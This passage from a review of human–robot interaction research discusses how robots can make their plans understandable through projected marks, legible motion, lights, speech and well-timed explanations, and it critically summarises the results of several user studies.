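Participants finished an average of 7.1 seconds after the robot when it projected nothing and 1.2 seconds after it when it projected both the disc and the animation (p = 0.01). The disc alone also helped significantly (p = 0.048), but the animation alone did not (p = 0.2). Compared with no projections, the combination reduced reported mental demand by 37% and frustration by 48%.

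The researchers conclude that combining marks has significant advantages, which is true in comparison with no marks. Compared with the disc alone, the combination reduced mental demand (p = 0.006) but did not significantly improve finish times. The finish times are also a rough measure, because the robot's speed varied at random and a slower robot made its partner look faster.

The researchers also calculated transfer entropy, which measures how much the timing of one event helps predict the timing of another. With both marks, the animated robot's stops helped predict when people picked up cubes (0.0148) more than the real robot's stops did without projections (0.0097). With the animation alone, the value was 0.0086, which is lower than without projections, although the paper describes it as higher. These values are all small, and they don't measure whether people understood the robot's plan.

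The best display may depend on the task. In *Mixed-Reality (MR) Enhanced Human–Robot Collaboration* (2025), ten people built toy planes with a two-armed robot. Before the robot moved, a headset showed them its plan in one of four ways:

- It highlighted the parts the robot would take.
- It added lines from the robot's grippers to those parts.
- It animated the path of the grippers.
- It animated both arms in full.

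Participants first had to choose two parts to pick up, and the best choice depended on what the robot would do. All ten chose the best parts with every display. Without a headset, four chose the best parts and three made the slowest choice. The perfect scores are hard to interpret because everyone did the task without a headset first, so they had already practised the assembly by the time they saw a display.

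The order of the four displays varied, so the comparison among them is more reliable. With the full-arm animation, participants' first move took a median of 2.0 seconds longer than the minimum possible. This delay was significantly shorter than with the lines or the gripper animation, but not significantly shorter than with simple highlighting. Participants also gave the full-arm animation the highest average ratings for fluency, safety, predictability and comfort. However, the paper lists the minimum times for the four displays as 12, 12, 11 and 11 seconds in one place and 11, 11, 12 and 12 in another. Because the delays are so short, this one-second discrepancy could change how the full-arm animation compares with highlighting or lines.

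### Explaining a detour with marks

In these three movement studies, the marks helped people predict where a robot would move or what it would pick up. The earlier experiments summarised in *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) also dealt mostly with a robot's path. Someone who watches the block-stacking robot put down the red block can already see the movement, but needs to know the reason for it.

*Projecting Robot Navigation Paths* (2021) reports an experiment in which a robot detoured around obstacles while participants were away. Afterwards, projected arrows showed its route and projected spheres showed the obstacles. Participants located the obstacles with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 83.2% when the robot described them in speech.

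*Mixed-Reality Robot Behavior Replay* (2022) summarises what seems to be the same experiment, with 665 participants. It reports that 60% could infer the reason for the detour from the projected replay alone, and that combining projection, speech and a physical repeat of the robot's actions worked best overall. This is encouraging for the mark on the blue block, but people saw the replay after the robot had finished, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mark made in advance would have stopped them from being puzzled.

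### Headsets, clutter and ambiguous symbols

Marking plans on the workspace takes equipment that speech doesn't. In *Alternative Modes of Interaction in Proximal Human-in-the-Loop Operation of Robots*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) compared headsets with projectors. A headset can show three-dimensional images and lets people select them, but it is heavy and narrows the wearer's view. A projector leaves people free to move, but it can draw only on surfaces, and people or objects may block its light. The researchers proposed headsets mainly for factories, where an employer can require workers to wear them; people at home are much less likely to put one on.

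Newer headsets still have these problems. In the 2025 assembly study, several participants said the headset made them less aware of what was beside them. With three of the four displays, most participants kept a greater minimum distance from the robot than they did without a headset. The researchers attribute this to the restricted view.

Marks also have to stay in the right place. Rosen and colleagues noticed that their images drifted by several centimetres during long use. A virtual arm that is slightly out of place may still be useful, but the same error could move an arrow from the R to the block beside it, and the observer would then expect the wrong word.

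Even accurate marks compete for attention. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, gave 30 people the same information about a robot dog through either a headset or a phone. Participants walked through a cluttered room in a simulated search-and-rescue task. When the researchers first paused the task, 13 of the 15 headset users knew where the robot was, compared with seven of the 15 phone users. But the headset users were no better at noticing hazards or predicting what the robot would do next, even though arrows on the floor showed its path for the next 4.5 metres.

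Eye tracking suggests why. People with headsets looked less at a map, but they spent 28% of their viewing time on the marks around the room. Both groups spent about 30% on the room itself. Qu and colleagues recommend using such marks more sparingly, for example showing directions only at key points. That advice favours a robot that chooses one informative arrow over one that labels every block, but none of these headset or projector experiments compared the two.

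A small set of marks is easier to learn, but there is much it can't express. Chakraborti and Sreedharan note that theirs can't show that one action will happen three steps after another. Similar symbols can also have very different meanings. In one of their demonstrations, a red cross marks blocks that the robot plans to use later, while a red error symbol marks the blue block that it can't reach. A person should leave the crossed blocks alone but could help by moving the blue one closer, and someone who confused the two symbols would do neither.

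## Robots in corridors and shared rooms: signalling by movement, light and sound

A robot can signal with its own movement without a headset or projector, and the people around it don't have to learn any symbols. Most research on such movement is about showing where a robot is heading. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) gave this idea a mathematical form that much later work builds on. In the paper's main example, a robot arm reaches for one of two objects that are close together. If the arm reaches straight for the right-hand object, an observer can't tell until late which one it will pick up, but swinging out to the right first makes this clear much sooner.

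### Bending a path to show the goal

The calculation uses the Bayesian observer from the office example, applied to a path. Suppose the robot's hand has moved from its starting point S to a point Q. Dragan and Srinivasa give the probability that it is heading for goal G as

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × e^(−(C(path so far) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)))

C(path so far) is the cost of the path up to Q, and V_G is the lowest possible cost of reaching G from a given point. The exponent therefore measures how much effort the robot would be wasting if G were its goal. C(path so far) is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the observer compares goals. Apart from the priors, the comparison depends only on how much closer the robot has moved to each goal.

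In an invented example, a green bottle stands 20 cm to the right of a red one, and both are 40 cm in front of the hand. Both are equally likely to be the target at first, and every 10 cm of movement costs 1. The table compares three routes to the green bottle when the hand has moved 20 cm forward.

| Position of the hand | Distance left to green | Distance left to red | Probability of green | Length of whole route | Likelihood compared with the direct route |
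| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 cm to the right (direct route) | 20.6 cm | 25.0 cm | 61% | 41.2 cm | 1 |
| 20 cm to the right | 22.4 cm | 36.1 cm | 80% | 50.6 cm | 0.39 |
| 60 cm to the right | 53.9 cm | 72.8 cm | 87% | 117.1 cm | 0.0005 |

The last column is for an observer who already knows that the goal is the green bottle. For an observer who doesn't know the goal, bending the path by 20 cm raises the probability of the correct goal from 61% to 80%. For one who does, the bent path is less than half as likely as the direct one, and so less explicable.

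To score a whole path, Dragan and Srinivasa average the true goal's probability over time and give early moments more weight:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be the time remaining. A rough version uses the probabilities a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. The direct route then scores 0.59 and the 20 cm bend 0.73. The robot starts with the direct route and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that raises the score. This calculation produced exaggeration, a standard technique in animation, without the researchers programming it in.

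In one experiment, 432 people recruited online watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human arm taking direct or bent paths to a goal. Some had to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. Their scores, which were higher for earlier correct answers, averaged 6.75 with the bent paths and 5.73 with the direct ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. Others rated how well each path matched their expectations, and the direct paths scored 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. Both differences were statistically significant, but the effects were small.

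People found HERB's direct path no more expected than the bent one. When the researchers asked five more people what path they expected HERB to take, each gave a different answer. One thought HERB's large hand would knock over the other object if it reached straight ahead, and another thought HERB would move one joint at a time. The formula must use a measure of efficiency that matches the observer's, and for an unfamiliar robot there may be no single measure that suits everyone.

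### Too much exaggeration

In the last row of the table, the hand is farther from both bottles than it was at the start, yet the calculated probability that it is heading for the green one is at its highest. This happens because the cost of the path so far cancels out of the formula, which also omits M0, the hypothesis that the robot is doing something else entirely. With Dragan and Srinivasa's cost function, the search can keep pushing the path outwards without end.

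In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how inefficient a robot's path could be. In their fuller 2014 account, they analysed responses from 297 people who watched a dot follow either the direct path or one with a limit between 10 and 320. Early correct guesses about the dot's goal became more common as the limit rose to 40, then levelled off. The researchers had expected a decline after that point but didn't find one.

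The researchers suspected that people were guessing at the beginning or waiting until the end, so they showed 90 others only the first half of a path. These participants were more confident and more often correct with a limit of 40 than with 320. With 320, they were also more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal, as people were when the office robot veered far to one side on a drawn map.

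A newer study, *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a moderate bend also works with a real arm. A person steers the arm with a game controller while the robot infers which object they want and helps them reach it. The arm's movement shows the robot's estimate of the person's goal, since the robot has no goal of its own. In a simulation with 20 people and two objects close together, participants correctly identified the inferred goal in 54% of trials when the robot moved efficiently, 96% with moderately legible motion and 99% with a stronger setting. Some people found the stronger setting too assertive.

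Fifteen people then tried a real robot arm. The task took 12% longer with legible motion (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9), but people put 27% less effort into the controller, presumably because they could see that the robot had understood them. The researchers didn't test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. Its mistake would be easier to see, but the arm would also pull harder in the wrong direction.

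### From arm movements to task plans

The same approach works for plans made of separate actions. Researchers introduced one version, transparent planning, in 2018. Their planner treats the observer's beliefs about the robot's goal as part of the situation, so each action changes both the world and the probability the observer assigns to each possible goal. Persiani and Hellström consider transparent planning equivalent to legible planning, but note that it uses the same model for the robot and the observer.

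Their own method separates the two models and works with standard planners:

1. An existing planner produces up to 200 different plans for the robot's true goal.
2. The robot translates each plan into its estimate of M_H.
3. After every step of each plan, it calculates how probable each candidate goal would seem to the observer.
4. It scores each plan by its average legibility over all steps, minus γ times the plan's cost in M_R, and chooses the highest score.

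For the third step, the robot calculates how efficient the observed actions would be for each goal g:

R(g) = (cost of the cheapest plan for g) / (cost of the cheapest plan for g that includes the observed actions)

The probability of the actions under g is then proportional to e^(R(g)/τ), where a smaller τ makes the observer more sensitive to waste. In one variant of the coffee errand, the hall leads to both the kitchen and the laundry room, while the dining room leads only to the kitchen. A robot in the hall has R = 1 for both jobs, so each has a probability of 50%. If the robot enters the dining room, the coffee plan costs 17 instead of 14, which gives R = 0.82. If the laundry job normally costs 10 and turning back from the dining room raises this to 16, its R is 0.63. With τ = 0.1, the probability of coffee is then 88%.

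Persiani and Hellström tested the method on ten problems from each of nine planning domains, with four candidate goals per problem. The table gives results for five domains when the simulated observer saw every action. A value of 2 means twice the optimal plan's value.

| Domain | Legibility, γ = 0 | Plan length, γ = 0 | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Plan length, γ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
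| Block stacking | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Kitchen tasks | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Grid navigation | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a penalty for cost, the block-stacking plans were more than six times as long as necessary, because the planner could raise the score by looping. With the penalty set at γ = 0.1, most of the legibility gains disappeared. According to the paper, legibility could always be increased, but the intrusion-detection plans showed no gain when the observer saw everything. The researchers tested the method only in simulation. Their observer also has no M0, so people might well mistake the longest block-stacking plans for a malfunction.

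Persiani and Hellström (2021), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, do something similar for robots that learn by trial and error. Their method lowers the value of an action if an observer might take it as a sign of a different policy. It also works for behaviour without a destination, such as collecting everything of one colour.

The method for task plans assumes that every plan in M_R has a valid counterpart in M_H, so it does not cover the coffee errand, where the robot's plan fails in M_H. Persiani and Hellström leave such cases to model reconciliation.

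### Showing an attempt that fails

A robot that can't finish a task stops before the part that would make its goal obvious. If a cup is too heavy, for example, the robot takes hold of it and stops, and an observer might think it has crashed. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) have the robot make a visible attempt instead. The robot keeps its hand on the cup and raises its elbow, as if straining to lift the cup.

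The robot works out this movement by making other parts of its body imitate what its hand would have done. Let m be the movement the hand can't make, and let v_b be the movement of another body part b, such as the elbow, the shoulder or the base. The robot looks for a smooth, collision-free movement that keeps the hand still and gives a high value of

Σ |v_b| × |m| × (cos θ_b)^k

Here θ_b is the angle between the two movements. Large movements in the right direction score well, and a higher k makes direction more important than size.

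Suppose the robot needs to lift a cup by 10 cm. Its elbow could rise 10 cm straight up or move 15 cm at an angle of 45 degrees. With k = 1, these movements score 100 and 106, so the elbow moves at an angle. With k = 3, they score 100 and 53, so the elbow goes straight up. Kwon and colleagues found that k = 1 produced an exaggerated lift in which the elbow twisted inwards, and they used k = 3 in their studies.

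They also tried moving each body part as it would have moved if the task had succeeded. When a robot pushed an immovable shelf, this made its arm swing to the left, because a successful push would have straightened the elbow. Copying the joint angles was no better, because it made the elbow go down when the robot was lifting the cup.

Two studies with 60 people each were used to design the attempt movements. People preferred a fast attempt followed by a slower return, and three attempts were clearer than one. The main study showed 120 people videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks. For half of them, the robot made the new attempt movements, and for the others it used the existing method of repeatedly approaching the object and backing away.

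| | Repeated approach | Attempt movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranked the correct goal first | 60% | 95% |
| Average rank of the correct cause, out of five | 3.02 | 1.98 |

Both differences were significant. People became almost certain of the goal. The cause also became clearer, but it was often not their first choice, partly because another option was that the robot wasn't strong enough, and the movement looks the same whether the cup is heavy or the arm is weak. The movement did make people less likely to choose explanations such as a flat battery or a software crash. Recognition of the goal improved most for pushing tasks, since a hand resting on a shelf shows little about what the robot is trying to do.

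A robot can compute an attempt in half a second to a few seconds, so it could respond to a failure as it happens. Kwon and colleagues limit the method to tasks where the hand can't move an object any further. The method can't show that the robot failed to grip something or didn't see it. The robot also has to be at the obstacle. A rescue robot could push against the rubble in a corridor to show that it can't get through, but it would first have to drive into the corridor its detour was meant to avoid.

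### Which side will it pass on?

In a corridor, people usually care more about how a robot will get past them than about its destination. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, compared movements that showed one or the other. Their 45 participants, mostly young adults from a university, walked back and forth along a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, putting stickers on a board at each end. A wheeled robot came towards them on every crossing. Each person did this with five versions of the robot, in varying order:

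- The destination version made clear which end of the hallway it was heading for.
- The fixed-side version chose left or right at random and clearly moved to that side.
- The adaptive-side version predicted which side the person would take and moved to the other.
- The Social Momentum version exaggerated whichever way of passing was already emerging from both their movements.
- The plain version only avoided collisions and made progress.

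After each trial, participants rated the robot's competence and their own discomfort on nine-point scales. The researchers also tracked everyone's positions and calculated how close the person and the robot would come if both kept their current speed and direction. The conflict-resolution time was how long before the closest point this predicted gap rose above 80 cm and stayed there. The researchers also estimated how much of the avoidance the robot had done.

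| Version | Competence | Discomfort | Conflict resolved before closest point | Robot's share of avoidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| Plain | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

The destination version did about as badly as the plain one, and it did significantly less of the avoiding. The most direct path down a corridor is also the clearest sign of which end the robot is heading for, so signalling the destination favoured driving straight at people. All three versions that signalled a side led people to change speed less abruptly, but only the two that adapted to the person were rated more competent than the plain robot.

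Participants also rated how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was heading, and these ratings didn't differ significantly between versions. The robot's destination was obvious in every version, which may explain the result. Asking which side the robot would take might have produced a different result.

Goyal and colleagues interpret an earlier resolution as a sign that people understood the robot's intention sooner. But the predicted gap also grows when the robot moves aside, even if the person hasn't noticed. The versions with the earliest resolution also avoided people the most, so the benefit may come partly from the robot giving way. The results rule out the simpler explanation that the robot just kept to the customary side. People passed on the same side in about 69% of all encounters. The fixed-side version followed this custom only 51% of the time but still resolved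 conflicts much earlier than the plain version, which followed it 76% of the time.

### Walking while distracted

Goyal and colleagues include inattention in the robot's model of the observer by dividing costs by a number, λ. In the bottle example, an attentive observer (λ = 1) is 80% sure of the goal after the 20 cm bend. A less attentive observer (λ = 3) is only 61% sure after the same bend, about as sure as an attentive observer would be after the direct path. As λ grows, the observer comes closer to judging every goal equally likely, whatever the robot does. This suggests that a robot should exaggerate its movements more for a distracted person, though the researchers haven't yet tested a robot that adjusts to people's attention.

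Their second study tested whether the existing movements still helped when people were distracted. Another 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They encountered the Social Momentum, adaptive-side and plain versions. Compared with the first group, they walked more slowly, at 0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11, and reported about twice the mental demand.

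Participants' movements differed significantly between the three robots, but their ratings didn't. They resolved conflicts 2.35 seconds before they were closest to the robot with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds before with the adaptive side and 0.81 seconds before with the plain version. They also changed speed less abruptly with Social Momentum than with the plain version. The researchers had predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence that it did.

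One suggested explanation is that distracted people may respond to a robot's movement without consciously interpreting it. The robot moving out of the way would explain the result just as well. The distraction was also fairly mild, since 91% of participants answered all the questions correctly.

### Comparing movement with lights and words

None of the hallway robots used lights or speech. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of signalling on Spot, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. The study used 78 short videos in which Spot was about to turn, start moving, pass a pedestrian or respond to one at a crossing. Spot signalled by leaning, crouching or moving its arm, or with indicator lights, a spoken phrase or the same phrase on a display. Each of 210 people recruited online watched ten videos. After each video, they predicted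 what the robot would do next, then rated their confidence in that prediction and their trust in the robot from 1 to 7.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 14% |
| Body language | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Speech | about 82% |
| Text | about 88% |

With six possible answers, people who saw no signal did slightly worse than random guessing, yet they were still moderately confident, averaging 4.7. Body language tripled accuracy but lowered confidence to 4.2. Speech and text raised confidence above 5.5. Differences in trust were not significant.

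The comparison gave the text display an advantage over body movements. The display read "turning left" and one of the answers was "Turn Left", so participants only had to match the two. The researchers also made the display larger than life-size in the videos and did not optimise the body movements to be legible.

Some videos combined signals. People were no more accurate with two agreeing signals than with a single light, phrase or text, though their confidence was highest, at about 6.1, when both signals were explicit. In other videos the signals conflicted; for example, the display might announce a right turn while the body turned left. Confidence fell more sharply when body language contradicted an explicit signal than when two explicit signals contradicted each other, but in both cases it stayed at or above the level with no signal. Conflicting signals reduced trust only slightly.

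Cohen and colleagues had expected conflicting signals to have a worse effect. People stayed fairly confident, but someone who confidently follows the wrong signal may step into the robot's path. A robot can also send conflicting signals by accident. If it turns its body to handle an object while driving straight on, people may mistake the turn for a signal.

### From videos to a museum

People watching a video have a clear view and few distractions. Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, ran the same test online and in person to see how much this matters. Their wheeled robot gave five messages: it was operating normally, wanted attention, was about to turn left, had an error, or had found its path blocked. It gave each one through either an LED strip or a small humanoid robot mounted on top. The humanoid sat still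 to signal normal operation. For the other messages it spoke and gestured, and for some it also turned its head.

The analysis covered 97 people who watched videos online and 139 visitors to a science museum in Munich, who watched the real robot in groups of 5 to 30. Participants chose the robot's meaning from a list and rated how easy it was to understand. Online, 65% of answers were correct, compared with 35% in the museum, and accuracy fell more for the lights than for the humanoid. Online participants could replay the videos, which may explain part of the drop.

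The next table combines both settings. For the blocked path, it shows how many people took the message to mean an error.

| Message | Lights | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 39% | 85% |
| Turning left | 33% | 77% |
| Error | 77% | 91% |
| Blocked path | 77% | 54% with speech, 28% without |

A pulsing red light worked well as an error signal because people already associate red with faults. A moving yellow light, modelled on a car's indicator, worked badly as a turn signal. Schreiter and colleagues recommend using lights to show a robot's status, and speech with gestures to show its intentions. They also conclude that lights are as effective as the humanoid robot for simple states such as errors, but in their results the humanoid was significantly better at signalling these too.

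The lights probably didn't signal the blocked path better than the humanoid did, although the result appears to favour them. The robot used almost the same red light for a blocked path as for an error, so people gave the same answer for both. The humanoid pointed at the obstacle and asked people to clear it, but the list had no answer meaning "the path is blocked", so someone who understood the request might reasonably have chosen "tried to get attention".

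### Where the results differ

The two studies' results differ most for lights as a turn signal. In Cohen and colleagues' videos, viewers predicted correctly from the lights 58% of the time across messages about turning and giving way. In Schreiter and colleagues' study, only 33% of people recognised the turn signal. The museum setting explains some of this difference. The designs also differed, with Spot showing a directional light on a large display and the other robot sweeping a light along a strip on its base.

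The two studies also seem to disagree about whether combining channels helps. Schreiter and colleagues' humanoid used several channels at once and did much better than lights, while Cohen and colleagues found that a second signal added no accuracy. Both results make sense if people understood the robots mainly from speech. Schreiter and colleagues tested the humanoid without speech only for the blocked path, so their results don't show how much the gestures contributed to the other messages.

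Movement had mixed effects on people's opinions of a robot. Participants in Kwon and colleagues' study considered a robot more trustworthy when it visibly attempted a task, but body language didn't significantly change trust in Spot. Kwon and colleagues asked people to compare two robots directly, which makes differences easier to notice. Their robot was also signalling a failure, while Spot was only signalling its next move.

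None of these studies asked people why a robot had taken a detour. Movement can show a goal, a direction, a passing side or an inability to move something, but the reason for a detour is often elsewhere, as in the coffee errand. Lights wouldn't convey that reason either, unless the person had learned a code for "the coffee maker is in the locker". Speech and text can give the reason, but the museum robot gave one only for an obstacle that everyone could see.

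## A home assistant that must decide when to explain itself

A robot that can speak can give its reasons, but constant commentary would soon annoy the people it lives with. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, from 2025, examines when a home assistant should explain itself and what it should say. In its main example, someone asks the robot to clear the used cups from the kitchen table and load them into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table than to the dishwasher, so the person expects it to go to the table first. Instead it drives to the dishwasher and opens it, because it can't open the door while holding anything.

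The robot's beliefs are what it takes to be true, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. Designers write these plans in advance. Each plan has a trigger (such as an order from the user), a condition that must hold, and a list of steps. A step can be a single action or a smaller plan with its own condition.

### What people want to be told

The researchers first surveyed 33 people from several academic institutions. Participants saw a picture of a kitchen and read about chores in which the robot did something unexpected. For each scenario, they rated their surprise, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated six possible explanations for usefulness from 1 to 5. The examples in this table are invented.

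| Content of the explanation | Example | Average usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The action | "I am going to the dishwasher." | 1.53 |
| The overall goal | "I am clearing away the cups." | 1.59 |
| The key facts behind the action | "The dishwasher is closed, and I can't open it with my hands full." | 4.38 |
| The key facts and a redundant action | The same, plus "Then I will drive to the table." | 4.06 |
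| Many current beliefs | The same facts, plus where the cups are and which lights are on | 3.88 |
| Many current intentions | "I will open the dishwasher, fetch the cups and load them." | 3.34 |

The first two explanations probably scored badly because the person could already see the action and had set the goal. Gong and Zhang's messages, which name an action and the task it serves, have the same weakness when the listener set the task.

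Explaining a goal can still help people who don't know it. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, 180 people wrote 1,800 explanations they would expect from a household robot. Most referred to something the robot had perceived, wanted or thought, such as an empty fridge or a wish to keep a plant healthy. These participants had read only what the robot did, so they hadn't been told its goal.

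In the kitchen survey, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). If the model used the 1-to-5 ratings directly, it predicts that 42% of people would want an explanation at a rating of 1 (not at all surprised), 71% at 2 and 89% at 3. A robot that explained only its very surprising actions would therefore leave many people without an explanation they wanted.

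These percentages are rough. The analysis appears to treat 120 answers from 33 people as independent, which would make the confidence interval too narrow. Every scenario also included a deliberately unexpected action, so the survey provides little evidence about routine work.

### Finding the surprising step

The robot predicts what will surprise the user from a list of action pairs in which the user expects the second action to follow the first. When it adopts a plan, it marks for explanation any action the user wouldn't expect after the previous one. It then adds that pair to the list so it won't explain it again.

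If the list starts empty, the robot explains every pair the first time it occurs. With 20 actions, there are 380 ordered pairs of different actions, so a new owner could hear a lot of explanations. Designers can reduce that number by starting the list with pairs that usually go together, such as opening a door and driving through it. They can also keep a separate list for each user, since the person who ordered the cleaning knows why the robot is entering the kitchen and somebody else may not.

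Before it performs a marked action, the robot works out what to say:

1. It collects the conditions that led it to adopt its current plan and any larger plans that contain it.
2. Starting with the marked action, it looks for the first step that will change one of those conditions.
3. It states the conditions and the steps up to that point.

In the kitchen, the robot marks the drive to the dishwasher. The relevant condition is that the dishwasher is closed. Driving there doesn't change this, but opening the door does, so the search stops at the door-opening step. The robot can then say, "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going there to open it."

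This explanation is short and true, but it may not answer the person's question. They could know the door is closed and still wonder why the robot doesn't bring the cups with it. A minimally complete explanation would have to mention that the robot needs empty hands to open the door. The robot's method includes this fact only if a designer has written it into one of the plans' conditions.

The published algorithms also need small fixes to handle their own example. The first starts checking at a plan's second action, but the drive seems to be the first action in the plan for opening the dishwasher, so the robot would have to compare the drive with whatever it did before that plan. The second algorithm's formula collects conditions only from the larger plans, although the accompanying text also includes the current plan. Without the current plan's condition, the robot might not mention the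 closed door.

The researchers ran both algorithms in a simulated household but didn't test them with users. Although the survey supports the kind of explanation they aimed for, it doesn't show that the list predicts what surprises people or that people find the resulting explanations useful.

In *Causal Robot Communication Inspired by Observational Learning Insights*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2022) propose that a robot choose which actions to talk about based on what those actions cause. They draw on research showing that infants copy the steps that produce a result and ignore unnecessary ones. Their robot replays a past task and speaks just before the important actions. For example, it says "I picked up a gearbox bottom from here" with its gripper above the spot. A home assistant using this method might comment on opening the dishwasher but not on driving to it, although the drive is what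 puzzles the person.

### Choosing the most informative statement

*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* describes a robot that chooses statements by how much they tell the listener. The robot compares every combination of a given number of actions from its plan, picks the most informative, and states those actions in the order it will perform them. It compares 45 combinations to choose two actions from a plan of ten, and 2,300 to choose three from a plan of 25.

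Besides their warehouse study, the researchers ran simulations in which the listener considered four possible goals and was unsure of four starting facts. After the first tenth of a plan, describing it in reverse was on average as informative as their method, because the last actions usually achieve the goal. Once the goal is clear, the actions that reveal what the robot believes are the most informative.

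The person in the kitchen already knows the goal, so the robot can start by explaining its beliefs. Suppose the person assigns only a 10% probability to the plan that includes opening a closed dishwasher. If the robot says it will open the dishwasher, it conveys log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits of information.

The same calculation could help the robot decide when to speak. If the robot is certain of its plan and beliefs, the gap between its model and the listener's is

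−log₂ P_H(robot's plan and beliefs)

The gap is large when the listener finds the robot's plan improbable. The researchers suggest that the robot say just enough to bring the gap below a threshold. But a large gap doesn't always mean the listener is puzzled. A robot can load eight cups in 40,320 orders. If the listener considers them all equally likely, the gap is about 15 bits, although no order would seem strange. The threshold would have to ignore differences that people don't care about.

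A robot could also judge a statement by what it helps the listener do. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns directions for reaching a place into guidance for a simulated traveller. The directions score well if the traveller takes an efficient, reliable route without replanning. The researchers collected 1,200 explanations for 24 maps. Their method suits a robot giving someone instructions better than one justifying its own behaviour, but a dishwasher explanation would still score higher if it helped the person decide whether to open the door themselves.

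### Explaining a little at a time

The kitchen robot needs to explain only one step, but when several facts about a job are new to the user, a robot can give them all at the start or spread them out. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) describe a man who has a broken-down car and no coffee beans on the morning of an early meeting. His voice assistant mentions the beans when it suggests instant coffee and the car when he needs to call a taxi, rather than telling him everything when he wakes up.

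The researchers split model reconciliation into pieces in the same way. The robot predicts which plan the person expects and finds the first action where its own plan differs. Just before that action, it gives the corrections needed to explain it. The researchers tried three rules for when a piece is sufficient:

- **Whole beginning:** the person's expected plan must match everything the robot has done so far as well as its next action.
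- **Next action:** only the next action has to match, on the assumption that a busy person won't reconsider earlier ones.
- **Any good plan:** at least one of the plans the person would consider best must begin as the robot's does.

The first rule prevents a later correction from making an earlier action look wrong. To guarantee this, the robot has to search backwards from its own model, which is slow. The researchers used a faster forward search that restarts when a later correction causes this problem, so the robot has to prepare all the corrections before it begins.

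Under the third rule, the robot doesn't explain a choice between equally good plans. It compares the lowest cost of any plan in the corrected M_H with the lowest cost of a plan that begins the same way as its own. If the two costs are equal, it doesn't need to explain anything yet.

Across ten simulated problems, a minimally complete explanation contained 4.8 corrections on average. The average was 5.0 under the whole-beginning rule, 6.3 under the next-action rule and 3.1 under the any-good-plan rule, with corrections usually given one or two at a time.

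The researchers also recruited 150 people online to supervise a simulated rover. They didn't tell participants that the rover had limited storage or that it had to calibrate its camera. Participants judged whether each of 30 actions was questionable, while also solving spatial puzzles. Two of the actions were random. The analysis covers the 94 people whose responses the researchers considered valid.

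| How the robot explained | Accuracy | Actions flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything at the start | 80.4% | 7.26 |
| The same corrections, split at random | 74.6% | 8.79 |
| Whole beginning | 85.8% | 5.25 |
| Next action | 85.2% | 5.33 |
| Any good plan | 87.2% | 4.94 |

The three planned methods did significantly better than the other two on both measures (p < 0.001), and participants reported less workload with them (p = 0.0068). The planned methods didn't differ significantly from one another.

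The random split contained the same corrections as the explanation given at the start, but had significantly worse results. Breaking up an explanation therefore doesn't help by itself, and each piece has to come when the person needs it. Shorter explanations can't account for the whole benefit either, since the whole-beginning method gave six corrections in this study and the explanation at the start gave five.

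If accuracy is the share of all 30 actions judged correctly, the figures also suggest that people who heard everything at the start wrongly flagged about 5.6 valid actions and caught 1.7 of the two random ones. With the planned methods, they wrongly flagged between 3.4 and 3.9 valid actions and caught about 1.5 random ones. Most of the improvement was therefore real, but people may have become slightly less watchful. With about 19 people in each group, the drop in random actions caught could be due to chance.

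### Where the estimate of surprise comes from

Each of these methods needs an estimate of what the person expects. Zakershahrak and colleagues assume a complete copy of M_H, and the informative robot needs probabilities for the listener's beliefs. The kitchen robot's list is much easier to build, but it doesn't record the circumstances. Once the robot has explained why it went to the dishwasher before the table, it treats that order as expected even on a day when the dishwasher is already open.

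A robot could instead learn from people's reactions. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of robot errors outside the laboratory, found that people visibly reacted to 97.67% of them. For 58% of the errors, someone also volunteered information about what had gone wrong. People took an average of 18.8 seconds to react, so the robot could use a reaction to improve its next prediction but not to warn the person in advance.

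These were errors, and people may react less clearly to a correct action that only looks strange. A robot also shouldn't take silence for understanding, because people may have disengaged. After several errors, they did so in 46% of interactions, for instance by looking at their phones or walking away.

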